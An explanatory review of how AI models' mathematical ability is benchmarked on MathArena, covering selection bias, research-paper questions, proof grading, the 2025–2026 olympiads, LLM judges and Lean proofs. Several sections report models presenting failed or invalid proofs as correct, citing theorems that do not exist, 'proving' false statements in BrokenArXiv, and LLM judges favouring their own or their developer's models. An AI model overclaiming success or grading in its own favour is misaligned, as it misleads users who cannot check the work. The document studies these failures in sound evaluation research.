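*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper Dekoninck led, argues that a benchmark paper is a snapshot. The benchmark's makers rarely run it on later models, top models soon saturate it, and it covers only one part of a broad ability. Readers then have to rely on model developers' own numbers or on a few favourite test questions. The paper recommends an evaluation platform whose maintainers keep testing new models, retire tests that are no longer informative, add harder ones, and publish the models' full answers. Of the benchmarks in the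 2025 paper, the team still maintains only Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems that gains a new problem every week.

Publishing the answers lets others reanalyse them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page, for example, gives results on 1,734 items. Others can't use FrontierMath this way because it is kept secret.

A platform with changing tests has trouble comparing models over time, because older models have not taken the newer tests and running every model on everything would cost too much. The team fills the gaps with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The estimated probability that model m answers question q correctly is

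p = σ(α_q(θ_m − d_q)),

where θ_m is the model's ability, d_q is the question's difficulty and α_q is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The team fits these values to the known results and then averages p over all questions. By this measure, the best model's average rose from 45% in May 2025 (o4-mini) to 84% a year later (GPT-5.5). Both figures are estimates, and they depend on which questions are on the platform. The ranking of models hardly changed when the team assumed the same α for every question.

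### Problems chosen because models failed them

To build a harder final-answer test, the team searched the 2025 contests for problems that models available that August could not solve. They gave each candidate problem to GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5, four times each. If all sixteen attempts failed, the problem went into a set called Apex, which has 12 problems. If only some failed, it went into the Apex Shortlist, which has 48.

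Selecting problems this way distorts the scores of the four models used for it. They start at zero on Apex by construction, but some of their failures were bad luck, so they would probably do a little better on a second run. Comparing them with a model that wasn't used in the selection is therefore unfair to them.

Selecting problems that models fail to solve also concentrates faulty problems. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates contain an error that makes them unsolvable, and that the models fail on only 20 of the sound ones. Half of the selected problems are then faulty, although the original error rate was 2%. Something similar happened with Apex. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, and the team had to discard half of them after more checking. Without that check, no model could have scored much above 50%, and readers would have mistaken this for a limit of the models.

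By May 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. Apex has only 12 problems, so the error on its score is about ±11 points by the team's formula. Still, within nine months a model could solve most of the problems that four leading models had failed to solve.

### Questions from new research papers

School contests won't get much harder, so the team turned to research. ArXivMath is a set of questions taken from the abstracts of mathematics papers published in the previous month. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, writes about 200 candidate questions a month, each with a single answer that a program can check. It then discards questions that make no sense without the paper or that one could answer by guessing from earlier work, and it adds conditions that the abstract left out. It also searches the web to confirm that the paper's authors have published in the field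 before. A person reviews the rest, which leaves about 30 questions. The tested models answer without web search because they could use it to find the paper.

GPT-5.5 solved 74% of the 103 questions from January to April 2026. By July, two models had scored higher on the 49 questions from June. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% in Anthropic's own test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7% on the MathArena leaderboard. Most of the rise is probably due to better models rather than easier questions, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about the same on both sets, with 66.4% on the earlier questions and 66.0% on the June ones.

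The supply of suitable papers may become a problem because the team drops any paper that mentions using AI in the research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If the rise continues, the rule will exclude much of current mathematics, and the remaining papers may not be typical of the field.

Results have been similar on new questions that mathematicians write directly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in the spring of 2026. After five leading models had each made one attempt, 41 questions were unsolved. Twenty runs each with three of the models reduced this to 16, and three runs with two models that think for longer reduced it to 2. This count is more generous than an average score, because a question counts as solved if one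 of dozens of attempts is correct. The drop from 41 to 2 also shows how much a result can depend on the number of attempts and the time a model has to think.

Open problems also avoid contamination, because they have no known solution that could leak into training data. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. All the solutions appeared after the training cutoff of every model tested, so none of these models could have memorised one.

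### When a score is too low

Unlike contamination, which makes a model look better than it is, faults in the testing make it look worse. The MathArena team calls this underelicitation. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists several cases from the team's own work, including some where the affected results were on the public leaderboard for a while.

In September 2025, the team let models run code up to 20 times per Project Euler problem, which seemed plenty. Some months later, a user suggested that the scores of some open models were too low. These models often came close to the limit, while commercial models were better at following the instruction to stay within it. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The original limit applied to every model, but the scores partly reflected how sparingly a model ran code, which few users care about.

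The team tries to reproduce a developer's published results before releasing its own, but this check missed a fault with Claude Opus 4.6. The team matched the model's nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, yet the model did badly on the Apex Shortlist, where it kept running out of space for its reasoning. The team fixed this with a setting that Anthropic's software warned against using because it was out of date. It learned of the setting only from people who maintain other benchmarks. The fault had no visible effect on easy problems, so reproducing a score on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence that a model will run properly on harder ones.

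Such gaps persist. In a footnote to its ArXivMath results, Anthropic says, without giving a reason, that its internal score for Claude Opus 4.8 is higher than the one on MathArena's leaderboard. Either MathArena underestimated the model's ability, or Anthropic used a more favourable setup than users get. To settle this, an independent tester has to know the model's settings almost as well as its developer does.

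## Grading written proofs instead of final answers

Most of the tests described so far check only the final answer. Using such a score to measure mathematical reasoning assumes that correct answers come from sound reasoning. A model cannot remember the answer to a new problem, but as Balunovic and colleagues point out, it can still find the answer by recognising a pattern or trying every possibility.

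A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how easy this can be. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For n = 2, the expression equals (2ᵏ + 2)/3, which is an integer only if k is even, so every odd k fails. For k = 2, the first four values of n give 1, 2, 5 and 14. A solver who stops here and guesses "all even k" has the correct answer, and a final-answer contest would give full marks for it. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, which is what the olympiad asks for.

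### Correct answers with invalid proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' correct answers come with faulty arguments. They asked models for full solutions to 112 of MathArena's final-answer problems, kept only the solutions with the correct answer, and had people check the reasoning. This was part of a larger project in which 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it.

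Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. When the team also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%, because roughly three in ten of its correct answers came with an invalid proof. The problems dated from 2025, and contamination would not easily explain why models with similar final-answer scores differed so much in their proofs.

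A model that writes an invalid proof may not have guessed the answer. The judges saw only the written solution, and the model may have worked out a missing step in its hidden reasoning. But users also see only the written solution, and the final-answer scores didn't show that o3's arguments were much less reliable than Gemini's.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

A few months earlier, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had tested models on the USAMO, a contest of six proof problems. They gave the problems to several reasoning models within hours of publication and tested more models later, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts graded the solutions, two to each problem, and awarded up to 7 points per solution, so a perfect score was 42. The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote its own, with points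 for partial progress.

In the first round, no model reached 5%. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had matched the top 1% of human entrants on AIME 2025, averaged 0.9. The models added later did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, or 30%. They earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. On the problem about even k, no model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points.

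The team's papers differ on whether Gemini's result could be contaminated. According to *Proof or Bluff?*, the model was available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best model released before the contest just below 5%, so it doesn't count Gemini among those models. The tested version's name includes the date 25 March, a few days after the contest, so *Beyond Benchmarks*, the later paper, is probably right.

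For each failed solution, the graders classified the first serious error as faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a wrong overall strategy, or a calculation error. Faulty logic was the most common. In one solution, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all of them. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. They were generally good at calculation, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long algebra instead of geometric insight.

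Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as correct. The only exceptions the team noted were two attempts by o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported some of its failed proofs with theorems that, as far as the team could tell, do not exist. In the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission of failure, and o3 generated all but five of those 114.

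Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, and that existing training methods might be insufficient for it. Their data support the narrower claim that, on six problems and without any selection among attempts, these models rarely wrote proofs that experts would accept. The scores don't show why. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, and some of the errors look like habits from that training. On the problem about even k, for example, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave the single number 2 as its final answer. Models may write poor proofs because they have had little training in it, and might still be able to learn. DeepSeek's rise from 2.0 to 12.6 points in one update fits this explanation, although the problems were public by then.

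### The gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, MathArena tested public models on the IMO, this time letting each model choose which proof to submit. The model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament until one was left. The Open Proof Corpus contains evidence that comparing proofs works better than marking them separately. On 60 hard problems, o4-mini's proofs were correct 26% of the time. This rose to 36% when it marked eight attempts one by one and submitted the best, and to as much as 47% when it compared them in pairs.

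Even with this selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 13.3 of 42 points. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, scored 16.0, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. One judge looked at some of the discarded proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

That same month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that unreleased models had scored 35, enough for gold. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that both had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its solutions, according to a post in *openai claiming gold medal results*, an online discussion that Jiang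 (2025) started. The thread also links to OpenAI's proofs, so others could check them.

These results don't contradict MathArena's, because they come from different systems. MathArena tested publicly available models. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on additional data for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Low scores for the public models were therefore little evidence of what the companies' models in development could do.

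The medals may also reflect less progress than the gap between 13 and 35 points suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that in the best of its four runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a medium-difficulty problem and got substantial partial credit on two easier ones. The unreleased models did not solve the hardest problem, so they had done little that public models could not nearly do. Olympiad marking magnifies such small differences, because a proof with one logical hole can lose most of its points.

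### Near-perfect scores in 2026

A year after the first USAMO test, the result had reversed. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, about 41 of 42 points. GPT-5.5 came out after the contest, so its score alone can't rule out contamination. The undergraduate Putnam competition of December 2025 provides cleaner evidence, because the team used only systems that were available at the time. With the organisers' agreement, the official jury graded six sets of solutions that it knew AI had written. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, running in a program that organises its work on proofs, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

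The strongest models can now write proofs, but other models with high final-answer scores may still do so poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat GPT-5.4 on MathArena's final-answer tests, 85.8% to 82.3%, but scored 74.4% on the proofs in USAMO 2026, about 21 points less than GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final answers and 47.0% on proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, contests this small cannot rank models reliably, but chance is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on USAMO.

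### Language models as graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the team has tried to replace them with language models since the first USAMO test. In 2025 this failed badly. Three LLM judges received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer, but two of them consistently gave points for unjustified reasoning. The largest relative error came from o3-mini grading its own proofs, which it gave 19.5 points, almost 22 times the human graders' 0.9. The factor is so large partly because the true score was close to zero. More seriously, o3-mini gave its highest score, 23.8, to QwQ, which had earned 1.2, so its grades were useless even for ranking the models.

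The third judge, o4-mini, gave scores much closer to the human graders' but favoured models from its developer, OpenAI. On average, it gave those models 8.5 points too many and other models 2.8 too many.

The Open Proof Corpus, which asked only whether a proof was correct, gave a more hopeful result. Two people graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each of them errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

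(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate p of about 5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when the team took the majority of five runs. If its errors are also independent of the human ones, its error rate in a single run was about 6%, close to a person's. Not every model could do this. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time, and GPT-4.1 reached only 61.4%.

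Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the contrast with the USAMO experiment to newer models, a larger set of problems, clearer prompts and the easier task of giving a verdict instead of points. They also found that three of the four models they compared were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own.

For USAMO 2026, the team returned to grading with points. A jury of three models graded every solution, and people then reviewed all the grades. The table gives three models' scores, in per cent, after human review, from the full jury, and from each judge alone.

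| Source of the grades | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human review | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Whole jury | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |

The jury was within a point of the human-reviewed score each time, and so was GPT-5.4 on its own. Gemini and Claude graded too generously, and not only on their own proofs. Gemini overrated Claude's by 19 points. All three judges graded GPT-5.4's nearly perfect solutions accurately, so flawed solutions are a better test of a judge. The agreement with human reviewers may look somewhat better than it is, because the reviewers checked existing grades instead of grading from scratch.

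Anthropic used a similar panel for the 2026 IMO, which took place in mid-July. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools, and a solution counted as correct only if three LLM judges all accepted it. They accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that had given scores that were too high on USAMO 2026, so the panel's verdict alone would be weak evidence. But human experts also graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7, for a total of 42 out of 42 points. A score of 29 was enough for gold.

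Others reported the same score. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first perfect result to dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds that Huawei also reported full marks, and that Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. An American investor who tried the problems on four other AI models said all of them scored the full 42 points. His test was informal, but so many systems now have perfect scores that the IMO can no longer distinguish the best ones.

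Proofs beyond olympiad level are even harder to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs. Reviewing a mathematical paper normally takes half a year or more. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal would. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

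### Proofs of false statements

Language models have become better at writing proofs, but they still tend to claim success when they have failed. To measure this tendency, the MathArena team built BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements based on mathematics papers from February to April 2026. A language model takes a result from a paper's abstract and changes it so that it must be false if the original is true, for example by reversing an implication. The team then asks the tested model to prove the changed statement. The model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. An LLM judge is almost perfectly accurate here because it only has to check whether the model claims a proof, not whether the mathematics is right. BrokenMath, the sycophancy benchmark mentioned at the start, is a forerunner that uses competition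 problems.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 72%. GPT-5.4, which had written nearly perfect proofs at the olympiad, scored 38%, so it claimed to have proved a false statement in more than half of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than 5%. A model that can solve hard problems may therefore still be a poor guide to whether a conjecture is true, especially for users who can't check the proof.

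The request presents the false statement as something to prove, which puts some pressure on the model. A mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture could instead ask whether it is true, and models might do better on that question. The score also doesn't measure ability on its own, because a model that always declined to give a proof would get 100%. GPT-5.5 did not get its score that way, since it also led on the other MathArena tests.

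### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof written in a formal language such as Lean needs no human grader and no LLM judge, because a program checks every step. In 2025, this certainty came at a high price. On a set of Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83%, while the best specialised model for formal proofs solved less than 19%. (A more elaborate private system, Seed-Prover, reached 50%.)

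ArXivLean tests the same skill on 41 results from research papers released in March and April 2026. A language model translates each result into Lean, and a human expert checks the translation. The tested models can run Lean code, search its libraries and save intermediate results. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for the best score at 17%, or 7 of 41 problems.

A model that fails here may still be able to find a proof. Much of modern mathematics has never been written in Lean, so a model may first have to build the missing definitions and lemmas, and a single problem can take thousands of lines. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the result as a limit on what models could do with Lean on a reasonable budget, and predicts that this will change.
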